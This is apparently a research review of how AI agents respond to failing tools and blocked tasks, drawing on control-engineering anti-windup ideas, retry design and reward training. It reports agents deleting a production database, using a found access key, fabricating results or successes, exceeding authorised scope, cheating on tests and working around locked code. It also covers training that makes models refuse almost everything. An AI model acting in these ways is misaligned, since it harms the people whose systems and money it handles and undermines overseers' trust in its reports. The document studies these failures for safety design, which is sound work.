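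The incident is relevant here because a tool failed before the harm began. The agent went to extreme effort, making more than four calls a second at about $3 each. The evidence that it took increasing risks is weaker, because the company had already given it permission to read and change the billing databases, and the account does not describe it moving from safer actions to more dangerous ones. The agent may have disrupted transactions just by repeating a kind of change it was allowed to make.

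An agent that waited for each result before choosing its next call could hardly have worked at that speed, so the software was probably making many calls at once. Churchill calls the loop recursive, which may mean that attempts started further attempts. If every failed attempt had started two more, the total would have passed 15,000 in the fourteenth round. The calls would then have accelerated dramatically because of the program's structure, not because of anything that had built up in the model. But a steady four or five calls a second would have produced the same total, and the published figures can't show which pattern occurred.

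Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, also tells the story secondhand. It comes from a news article, Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), and the report behind it, *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant describes the organisations in its case studies only by type, such as "a global healthcare organization", so outsiders cannot ask the company for its logs. Churchill writes that the agent treated failure as "a reason to retry harder". The figures support the claim that the agent retried, but not necessarily that it retried harder.

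People may also lack feedback during such an incident. Amazon's cloud service records a call in its activity log within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Someone watching only the bill would have seen nothing unusual while a loop like this one ran. A spending cap that the software checked before each call would not have required anyone to watch.

### One obstacle and a deleted database

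In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later. The account comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who asked the agent to explain itself. The agent wrote that it had deleted the database to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that it should have asked first or found a safer solution.

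The credential mismatch may have given the agent a failure signal before it acted. But the account includes no mention of repeated attempts, a tool that stopped responding or growing pressure. The agent seems to have gone from one problem straight to a disastrous remedy, like the agents that Liwen Wang and others observed switching to a dangerous substitute after an ordinary fault. It took a serious risk with almost no effort, which isn't evidence of windup. The nine seconds cover only the deletion, not the time the agent had been stuck.

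Details of the case also changed as the story spread. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that the agent found an Amazon access key in the company's code and used it to reach the database. Mallett does not mention a key, and wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Only the original log could show whether the agent looked for the key because it had been refused access or simply came across it, a difference that matters a great deal for this report's question.

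### What incident reports leave out

Both stories became public because something expensive happened. Nobody writes an article when an agent meets a corrupted record, reports the problem and stops, so we can't tell from published stories how often failures end in disaster. Ten published disasters could come from 1,000 failures of which 1 per cent went badly, or from 10 million of which one in a million did. The risk per failure would be 10,000 times as high in the first case.

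Larger collections do not solve this. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. Even if every case were verified, calculating a rate would require the number of agents that ran into trouble and did no damage. The cases could be evidence about windup only if each one also recorded what feedback the agent had been getting, as the PocketOS example illustrates.

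An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model produces it afterwards from the text in its history. After the ten cycles in Szeider's study, Szeider replaced the model behind each agent with other models and asked them to rate the agent's inner experience from 1 to 10. Each new model was "assessing itself" from a history that a different model had written, and ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9 depending on the model. Models might agree more about why an agent deleted a database than about whether it had experiences, but a model that had no part in the deletion could still produce a fluent confession.

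PocketOS's agent may well have given the true reason. A timestamped log showing the credential error just before the deletion would support that reason much better than the agent's confession does. For the accounting agent, call times would show whether the calls sped up, and the formatting tool's results would show whether it returned errors, false values or nothing.

Even complete logs would usually lack the most informative part, the agent's behavior after the fault is repaired. Testing for carry-over requires that record, but a company that finds an agent spending $50,000 an hour will shut it down rather than repair the fault and let it continue.

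## Anti-windup principles as rules for scaffolds

Companies that deploy agents have to decide how those agents will handle failures before anyone knows whether agents show windup. Control engineers use five main measures against windup and lost feedback, and each has a rough counterpart in a scaffold.

| In a controller | In a scaffold |
|---|---|
| Limit the integral | Limit retries, spending and the failures left in the history |
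| Feed back the action that the actuator delivered | Tell the agent whether an error is temporary, fixable or beyond its control |
| Hold the integral until a valid reading arrives | After a timeout, check whether the action took effect |
| Fall back to a safe output | Let the agent stop |
| Switch between person and controller without a jump | Pass on what the next person or agent needs to know |

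Researchers have tested several of these counterparts on agents, but they mostly measured completed tasks or duplicate actions, not escalation.

### Windup in computer networks

Ordinary programs had to cope with missing replies long before AI agents did, and they usually send the request again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on running large services, shows how this can go wrong. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 new ones every second. It rejects 100 in the first second, and the senders try those again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 in the following second, and the number keeps growing.

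The rejected requests waiting to be retried are a running total of the server's past shortfalls, much like the heater's integral. If the senders never give up, 6,000 requests are waiting after a minute. If new requests then fall to 9,000 a second, the server can clear only 1,000 of the waiting requests each second, so it stays at full load for another six seconds. After two minutes of overload, it would stay at full load for another twelve seconds. These estimates are optimistic, because rejecting a request also takes work. Google warns that the overload may continue until someone cuts the number of requests drastically.

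*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which retries keep a service overloaded even after its capacity recovers. A service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still too high, so requests keep failing and senders keep retrying.

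In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework for failures of this kind, which outlast their triggers. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) describes them as rare, but Huang and colleagues count four among 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the framework's novelty, because control engineers already knew about such problems.

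Retry storms are therefore a clear case of carry-over in software, and they don't require a language model. An agent's scaffold could produce one even if the model had no tendency to escalate.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. In Google's example, three layers above an overloaded database each make up to four attempts, so one user click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. An agent adds another layer. Suppose a network library tries each request four times, the scaffold runs each failed tool call four times, and the model makes the same call four times. The service then receives 64 requests, although the model's history shows only four calls.

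Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, recommends retrying only at the layer directly above the failure. When that layer gives up, it passes on an error that means the other layers should not retry. Under this rule, the service in the example would receive four requests.

Engineers also slow the retries down. Exponential backoff doubles the wait after each failure, and a random variation in the wait stops many senders from retrying at the same moment. A program that retries every second makes 600 retries in ten minutes, while one that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it each time makes nine. But Brooker (2022) points out that backoff only postpones the load when there are many senders, because each new sender arrives with no information that the others have slowed down. A company that starts thousands of agents on separate tasks would have this problem, so its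 agents would need a shared limit.

A retry budget is such a limit. Google allows three attempts per request and also stops a client from retrying when retries reach 10 per cent of its requests. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone would let the load almost triple, while the 10 per cent limit holds it to about 1.1 times the original.

AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a retry budget called a token bucket. Each retry removes tokens and each success puts some back. The bucket can't go below empty, so a long outage leaves the program in the same state as a short one. Clamping limits the heater's integral in the same way.

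A circuit breaker goes further and blocks requests for a while after too many have failed. Brooker (2022) warns that breakers on the sender's side can make partial outages worse. If one of ten databases fails, for example, a breaker that doesn't distinguish between them may also block requests to the other nine.

These safeguards suit programs that can only repeat a request or give up, but an agent that has used up its retries on one tool may try to reach the same database with another tool.

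### Limiting retries, spending and history

The simplest counterpart to clamping is a cap on what the agent can use. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a scaffold with separate budgets for retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to another model, time and money. Failed attempts count against these budgets. When one runs out, the scaffold accepts a poorer result, hands the task over or ends the run.

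Some scaffolds also intercept repeated calls. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark in which agents solve mathematical problems with tools, an agent that repeats a call gets a stored copy of the earlier result and a reminder not to repeat itself. This is sensible for arithmetic, where the same question always has the same answer. It would have done harm in the vending simulation, where checking the inventory again is an identical call, because Claude 3.5 Haiku would have kept getting the old result from before its goods arrived.

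A spending cap works only if the scaffold applies it before each call. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, tested a gateway that counts the cost of a call only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. An agent that has spent $9.90 of a $10 limit and makes a $3 call ends at $12.90, or at $309.90 if it starts 100 such calls at once.

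*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with limited permissions, avoids this by reserving, before each call, the maximum amount the call could use, then releasing whatever is left over afterwards. If the amount used is unknown, the system cautiously counts the full reservation as used.

*SPOQ* (2026), a paper on a system in which several agents write software together, reports that one runaway agent spent about $15 before anyone noticed, and estimates that ten or more agents could waste over $100 an hour. It recommends a warning at 80 per cent of the limit, slower service at 90 per cent and a halt at 100 per cent. The warning should probably go to the operator, not the agent, because Anthropic found that the "desperate" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose when the model noticed it was running low on its text budget.

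The right cap on attempts depends on when an agent's further attempts become useless, which no specification gives and nobody can measure directly. A cap that is too low makes agents abandon work they could have finished, and one that is too high lets a stuck agent continue for a long time.

A scaffold can also limit the failures in the agent's history, but deleting them had mixed results in the experiments on history. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tried a more selective method. Their scaffold saves a checkpoint of the simulated world and the agent's history before each action. The same language model, with different instructions, reviews the run when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps. If the run is going badly, the scaffold looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent could avoid the failure, and restores both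 the world and the history.

The scaffold also keeps a short memory with four parts: the goal, facts about how the world works, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current location and possessions, because the rollback makes that information false.

Yu and colleagues compared the parts of the method on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3.

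| Method | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 67.89% | not reported |
| Keep the lesson, no rollback | 70.48% | 36.5 |
| Roll back, no lesson | 69.37% | 46.7 |
| Roll back and keep the lesson | 76.75% | 42.4 |

The lesson alone added 2.6 points and rollback alone added 1.5, but together they added 8.9. The scaffold rolled back less than once per task on average, so the gain didn't come from repeated restarts. The full method also had the best average across three benchmarks for each of three models. On GAIA, a set of research questions, though, Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better with a method that only kept lessons.

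Facts and milestones accumulate in this memory, but each new failure analysis replaces the previous one. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned without rereading a growing list of failures. If such a list causes windup, this design should reduce that windup. This remains a prediction because Yu and colleagues measured success rather than windup.

Rollback can't undo every action outside a simulation. A scaffold can restore files, as one did on GAIA, but it can't unsend an email. Restoring only the agent's history would then be dangerous, because the agent would have no record of sending the email and might send it again. An observer has the same kind of error when it bases its estimate on the command sent to a saturated motor instead of the motor's actual output.

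### Telling the agent what went wrong

Back-calculation works because the controller receives feedback on how much of its command the actuator delivered. An agent often receives only an error message and has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested whether a sentence of guidance helps in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Kind of error | Example | Guidance |
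|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A dropped connection | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Beyond the agent's control | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A missing file | None |

The position of the guidance mattered as well as its content. The researchers tried putting it at the end of the tool's error message, in a new message after the error, and in a note that replaced the failed call. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message worked best overall. On failures taken from real coding sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points for each of the two models tested, to 56 and 58 per cent.

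The results also count against simply trimming failures from the history. Like Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B failed to stop once the failed call was removed. Even with the added order "Do not call any tool again", the smaller model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the failed call stayed and a new message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. For the other models, removing the call and keeping it gave almost equal results on average. A scaffold that trims failures safely for one model may therefore keep another from giving up when it should.

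The researchers then built the method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine estimates the kind of error from its wording and adds the note for one turn. They tested it on explicit errors from Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze and from Kraishan's tasks.

| Change with the notes, in percentage points | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ToolMaze | +14.2 | +10.5 |
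| Correct final records on Kraishan's tasks | −1.1 | +0.5 |

Most of the gain on ToolMaze came from temporary errors. When a tool failed only on the first call, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3 to 43 per cent. Kraishan's tasks may have left little room for improvement, because a missing tool was the only fault that had clearly affected the final records. The engine classes a missing tool as ambiguous, so it gave no guidance for that fault.

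Better information would probably have helped more than a better position for the guidance. The engine gave correct guidance for 29.8 per cent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, none for 66.3 per cent and the wrong guidance for 3.9 per cent. When the researchers gave the scaffold the exact type of fault they had injected, success was 17 to 19 points higher than when the engine inferred it, even though the guidance was then in the tool's error message, a weaker position. The tool or the scaffold usually has more information about a failure than the error message contains, so it should label the error itself.

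A small test with a coding agent comes closer to measuring escalation. A data service refused access, and the right response was to report the refusal. With the notes, the agent did so after a single request in all 12 runs. Without them, Qwen3-8B made 7.7 requests on average and reported the refusal in 67 per cent of runs, while Qwen3-32B made 3.8 and reported it in half. They also wrote files of invented results, Qwen3-8B in a third of its runs and Qwen3-32B in half. The percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks, but the notes reduced both repeated requests and fabrication.

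Wrong guidance has the same effect as giving back-calculation the wrong heater limit. An agent told that a permanent error is temporary has a reason to keep trying. The new message also adds a risk that a heater doesn't have, because it repeats the tool's error text where user instructions normally appear. An attacker who controls the tool could use that text to give the agent orders.

### Checking before trying again

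Emerson's PIDPlus controller stops updating its integral when readings stop arriving. The equivalent rule for an agent scaffold is to treat a timeout as an unknown result rather than a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a scaffold that checks the system's actual state after an unclear result and repeats the action only if the check shows that the action did not take effect.

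The agent ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and had two simulated office tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. The table gives the results at the highest fault level, with 25 runs per cell.

| Result | Retry at once | Check first |
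|---|---|---|
| Customer task completed | 64% | 100% |
| Customer task with duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice task completed | 96% | 100% |
| Invoice task with duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |

The improvement over an ordinary agent is probably smaller, because the researchers instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking, and a capable model might have checked unprompted. The table also shows that success rates do not always reveal duplicates. With the check, all the customer tasks counted as completed, although a fifth of the runs contained a repeated action.

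Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate test at a medium fault level, an agent that retried at once completed about 58 per cent of tasks. One that checked, then retried if necessary, completed 72 per cent, and one that checked but never retried completed 80 per cent. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but the retries brought no visible benefit.

A check can also be accurate and still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent sends a payment at 12:00 and the connection times out at 12:01. The agent looks for the payment, finds none and sends it again at 12:02. At 12:03 the bank processes the original request, which had been stuck in a queue, and then the second one.

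Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often leading models told to act exactly once duplicated an action whose confirmation had gone missing. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, they duplicated 0.5 per cent of these actions. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs, and when the network had delivered the request twice, the figure was 74 per cent. Li also proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain on its way.

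The usual remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. In Li's tests, offering a key for every action that changes something cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent, a larger reduction than even an hour of waiting per run achieved. The agents reported success in 90 per cent of the runs that contained a duplicate, so users could not have relied on the agents to tell them about duplicates.

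Keys help only if the agent uses the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as "Alternative key string". The related models Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. It is safer for the scaffold to attach the key itself, and Li found that software that does this worked unchanged in different scaffolds.

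Control loops can correct the effects of a late command more easily than agents can. If the command opens a valve too far, the next reading shows the error and the controller closes the valve a little. An agent that discovers a duplicate payment can't cancel it by adjusting the next payment.

### A safe way to stop

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents behave more safely when they have permission to quit. They ran 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In each scenario, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

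One version of the instructions only allowed the agent to quit, which raised the average safety score by 0.17. Another required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm from any possible action, but not if it could safely gather more information first. These detailed rules raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, detailed rules | Change in helpfulness | Runs in which it quit, detailed rules |
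|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Average helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because the 12 models averaged just 1.0 out of 3 before they could quit. GPT-4o's score still fell by about a quarter. The same rules might reduce helpfulness more for a company whose agents usually succeed.

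An agent that quits before doing anything risky gets full marks for safety, so the rules may have raised the safety score mainly by ending runs, not by making the agent more careful in the runs that continued. If every run in which Claude quit scored 3, its remaining runs averaged only 0.2. Ending runs is still useful, but a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which never quit, got no benefit from the rules.

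ToolEmu's agents faced unclear requests rather than broken tools, so the study is only indirect evidence about failed feedback. ImpasseBench's results with a handover tool support the same rule for blocked tasks. In both studies the agent had to choose to stop, whereas a controller's fallback starts automatically. A scaffold can imitate that fallback by ending the run itself once the agent reaches a limit.

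Stopping is not always safe. An agent moving customer records to a new database might stop after deleting the old copies of records it has not finished transferring. The scaffold's designer has to decide in advance which state is safe to leave behind, and let the agent finish or undo a step to reach it.

### What a handover has to contain

Bumpless transfer works because the controller starts from the actuator's actual setting. A person who takes over from an agent likewise needs to know what has changed. Suppose the agent that sent the payment stops after the timeout and writes "Payment failed, please help." An accountant may then pay the bill again. A better note would include the amount, the time, the idempotency key, and the fact that the agent received no reply and found no payment when it checked a minute later. The accountant would then know to wait or ask the bank.

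The memory that Yu and colleagues designed for rollback is a good starting point for such a note. It already covers the goal, established facts, earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. A handover also needs

- the changes that the agent has left in place, because nobody has rolled them back
- any actions whose results are still unknown
- the help that the agent needs and the condition for resuming work.

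The scaffold should take the list of actions from its own log. A controller in manual mode can measure the operator's setting, but a person reading an agent's note depends on the agent's account, and many handover requests in ImpasseBench gave incomplete accounts.

Handing control back to the agent needs similar care, because its history still ends with a refusal and the person may have changed other things while fixing the problem. The scaffold could leave the refusal in place, add a new message saying that access now works, and make the agent read the current state before it acts. This follows the arrangement that worked best in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, although that study tested messages about errors, not repairs. ImpasseBench's agents resumed with their full history and did about as well as unblocked ones. Nobody has compared this with resuming from a short note, so it is unclear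 how much of the history an agent needs.

### One harmful call fits inside any cap

Bonagiri and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to send all the Bitcoin in an account to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without the option to quit, the agent assumes the first is correct and sends everything there. Given only that option, it recognises the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. It stops to ask only when it also has detailed rules.

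The transfer takes one call. No tool has failed, so there is nothing to retry and there are no accumulated failures to clear. A cap of ten calls would allow the transfer, and so would a spending limit that counts only the cost of running the agent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds would also have stayed within any reasonable limit on effort.

Caps on the number of calls reduce risk when each call carries a small chance of harm. At 1 per cent per call, cutting a run from 100 calls to ten lowers the chance of at least one harmful call from 63 to 10 per cent. But the lower cap cuts off much of the useful work, and it doesn't prevent a harmful call among the first ten.

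As with the heater, limiting risk requires a separate safeguard. For an agent, this is a rule about which actions it may take, however many calls it has left. *Agent libOS* deliberately separates permission from spending. Its budgets limit how much permitted work can run but never grant permission, and accurately recording the spending afterwards can't undo an action's effects. *SPOQ* also lists spending limits and protection against destructive commands as separate problems.

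A scaffold could give the agent credentials that let it read a database but not delete it, and require a person's approval for each deletion. Such rules cover only the routes their designer thought of. The sqlparse agent could not edit the locked source code, so it planted substitute code in a file it could edit.

An approval rule also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. For consultations with people, *SPOQ* suggests a time limit, after which the agent skips the step, aborts or proceeds as best it can. Proceeding may be reasonable if the question was about the colour of a button. Proceeding with a deletion would treat a missing reply as permission, so the scaffold should keep the deletion blocked for as long as no one replies.

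## Training agents to retry, stop or hand over

A scaffold can limit an agent from outside, but it works better if the agent already tends to stop at the right time. Developers shape that tendency with reinforcement learning, the training stage that Chen and colleagues blame for over-persistence. During that stage, coding agents often earn a reward only if their work passes the tests.

### Why a reward for success favours continuing

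Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for anything else. If another attempt carries no penalty and has a 1 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.01 on average, while stopping is worth 0. This holds after every failure, so the agent should never stop. Sixty more attempts would give it a 45 per cent chance of finishing. If the task is impossible, stopping and continuing both earn 0, so the agent still has no reason to stop.

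This changes if attempts have a cost or if stopping earns something. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, c its cost, and s the reward for handing over. Let D be the expected penalty for harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the penalty. Handing over now earns s. Making one more attempt and then handing over if it fails earns p + (1 − p)s − c − D on average. The agent should therefore continue only if

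p > (c + D)/(1 − s)

The table applies this rule to a task where the chance of success is 40 per cent on the first attempt and halves after each failure.

| What the reward includes | Chance of success needed to continue | Attempts before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | above 0% | no limit |
| Success, and a cost of 0.02 per attempt | above 2% | 5 |
| The same, and 0.5 for handing over | above 4% | 4 |
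| Success, the cost, and a 1% chance per attempt of harm with a penalty of 10 | above 12% | 2 |
| Success, the cost, and 0.96 for handing over | above 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the agent hands over at once, although five attempts would have finished the task about 60 per cent of the time. It gives up early because it earns a reward for every handover, even when it could have finished the task.

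A trainer can avoid this by rewarding a handover only if the task really was blocked. The agent can then try again and still receive s afterwards if the task is blocked, but it gets nothing for giving up on a solvable task. It should therefore continue while p > c + D, however large s is. It still has a reason to hand over before it runs out of steps. But the trainer has to know which tasks were blocked.

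### Does training make models less willing to stop?

In ImpasseBench, half of the models trained to write code almost always stopped on their own before the step limit, so the reward for success can't be the only thing that determines whether a model keeps going. Laboratories publish too little about their rewards to explain why the models differ. Some may penalize each step or include unsolvable tasks in training.

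Many training methods run the same task several times and reinforce the runs that scored above the group's average. If every run fails, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Such training therefore can't directly teach an agent to persist at impossible tasks. However, it can reward persistence at hard but possible tasks, and the habit may carry over to impossible ones.

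Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The aim was for the models to refuse puzzles that were too hard for them. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved, refused or got wrong.

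| Training | 8B model: solved | Refused | Wrong | 14B model: solved | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 | 63.3 | 7.9 | 28.9 |
| Reward for success only | 64.1 | 0.3 | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.2 | 41.4 |
| Refusal earns 0, wrong answer −1 | 62.7 | 0.5 | 36.8 | 68.2 | 24.6 | 7.2 |
| Refusal earns 0.5, wrong answer −1 | 63.4 | 0.6 | 36.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
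| The same as "refusal earns 0", plus added refusals | 61.0 | 37.2 | 1.8 | 67.3 | 32.5 | 0.3 |

When training rewarded only success, so that a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, the 8-billion-parameter model almost stopped refusing. Before training, it gave a wrong answer to 65.5 per cent of the puzzles it failed to solve and refused the rest. After training, it gave a wrong answer to 99 per cent. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found the same tendency with unanswerable maths problems. Standard training could cut refusals on those problems by more than 80 per cent.

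These studies support the reward argument, but only for questions that a model answers once. Giving a wrong answer to a puzzle is different from making dozens of useless tool calls, and neither study measured unauthorised actions.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A higher reward for refusing didn't help the smaller model. When a refusal earned 0.5, a rational agent would have refused any puzzle it had less than a 75 per cent chance of solving. The model refused 0.6 per cent of puzzles and got 36 per cent wrong.

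Guan and colleagues argue that models refuse too rarely during training to learn that refusing scores better than a wrong answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model refused 13.9 per cent of the test puzzles. Their remedy was to take each wrong attempt, remove the final answer, and replace it with a refusal and a short summary of the model's progress. The model then learned from both versions, with the wrong answer scored −1 and the refusal 0. Wrong answers fell to 1.8 per cent, and the model solved slightly more puzzles than before training.

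Shi and colleagues found a simpler remedy for maths. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the model's tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closest to training a model to ask for help. It trains the model to refuse a question that lacks essential information and then clarify the problem, as an agent does in a good handover.

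### How a model learns to surrender

Training can also make a model refuse too often. Guan and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals. It worked on Countdown, but the 8-billion-parameter model then refused 95 per cent of Sudoku puzzles, which were not in its training, and solved none. It had solved 47 per cent before the fine-tuning.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sensible scoring rule can cause a similar collapse. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. A rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 per cent for λ = 1 and 82 per cent for λ = 4.5.

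Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training updates, its median probability of answering easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to reply, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had evidently taught it to decline all questions.

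The collapse lasts because a model that almost never answers has little chance to learn that answering is rewarded. In Che and colleagues' equations, the learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. That product is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.008 when P is 0.008. The term that normally pulls a model back toward its original behaviour shrinks by the same factor. This resembles the motor program that stopped exploring after its requests drifted too far past the limit. A larger model in the study recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

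Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only once the model is in use. The larger model, trained this way, answered 98 per cent of questions and got 94 per cent of those right. Outside a simulation, agents can't safely try every action to see whether it works. But an agent could report at each step how likely it thinks a block is, and the scaffold could use that estimate to decide when to hand over.

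*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for agents that search for information. A refusal earns 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so if that chance is 90 per cent, refusing earns 0.1. The method also lowers the reward when the model refuses too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. Trainers need to watch for both errors, which *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures in tool-using agents using paired tasks.

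### Impossible tasks in OpenAI's training

The GPT-5 system card (2025) gives an unusually direct account of such training. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked the network or hardware access they needed. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. The table compares how often GPT-5's reasoning version and the older model o3 gave deceptive responses in similar tests.

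| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. Nor did it make GPT-5 stop reliably at other obstacles. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the software repairs unless it had an explicit way to ask for help. Training an agent to admit failure in a report may not teach it to avoid forbidden ways to succeed.

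Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

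Training can evidently produce large differences, but this comparison doesn't show which change mattered. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI changed everything from the composition of the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The card also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

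### Training on tool errors

Agents also need to learn when another attempt is worthwhile. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) injected failures into records of agents using tools. GPT-5 then wrote a suitable response to each failure, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a list of about 55 and follows the recommended action.

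| Gemma 3 12B | Failures from which it recovered |
|---|---|
| Without this training | 23.75% |
| Trained on ordinary tool-use records | 32.76% |
| PALADIN without the list | 61.4% |
| PALADIN with the list | 89.68% |

(The abstract also gives the last figure as 89.86 per cent.) The model learned little about recovery from ordinary records, which mostly show tools working. PALADIN also cut the share of failures in which the agent invented a success from 71 to 17 per cent, while adding about one step per task. But GPT-5 wrote the examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agent may have learned partly to do what GPT-5 grades well.

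The list distinguishes errors that justify a retry from those that don't. After a denied permission, the agent should stop and report the problem. After an internal server error, it should retry, waiting longer before each attempt, and stop after three or four failed attempts. It should also retry after a timeout, although this could repeat a payment that had already gone through.

Wang and colleagues instead train agents to make fewer failed calls. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, gives each run a second score, the share of its tool calls that the tool could execute. It compares both scores with those of other runs of the same task, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. The results are called advantages, and the method combines them with a weight w:

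combined advantage = (1 − w) × success advantage + w × tool advantage

Suppose four runs all fail, and 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of their calls were valid. Their success advantages are all zero, so the agent would learn nothing from training on success alone. The run with 80 per cent valid calls has a tool advantage of about 1.16, so with w = 0.5 its combined advantage is 0.58, and training makes its choices more likely.

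The method had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and environment. For Qwen3-8B in the household simulation ALFWorld, success rose from 31.2 per cent with a reward for success alone to 41.2 per cent, and the share of the history taken up by failures fell from 8.7 to 2.8 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, adding the tool score to the reward raised that share from 23.7 to 36.1 per cent, whereas calculating a separate advantage for the tool score cut it to 10.1 per cent.

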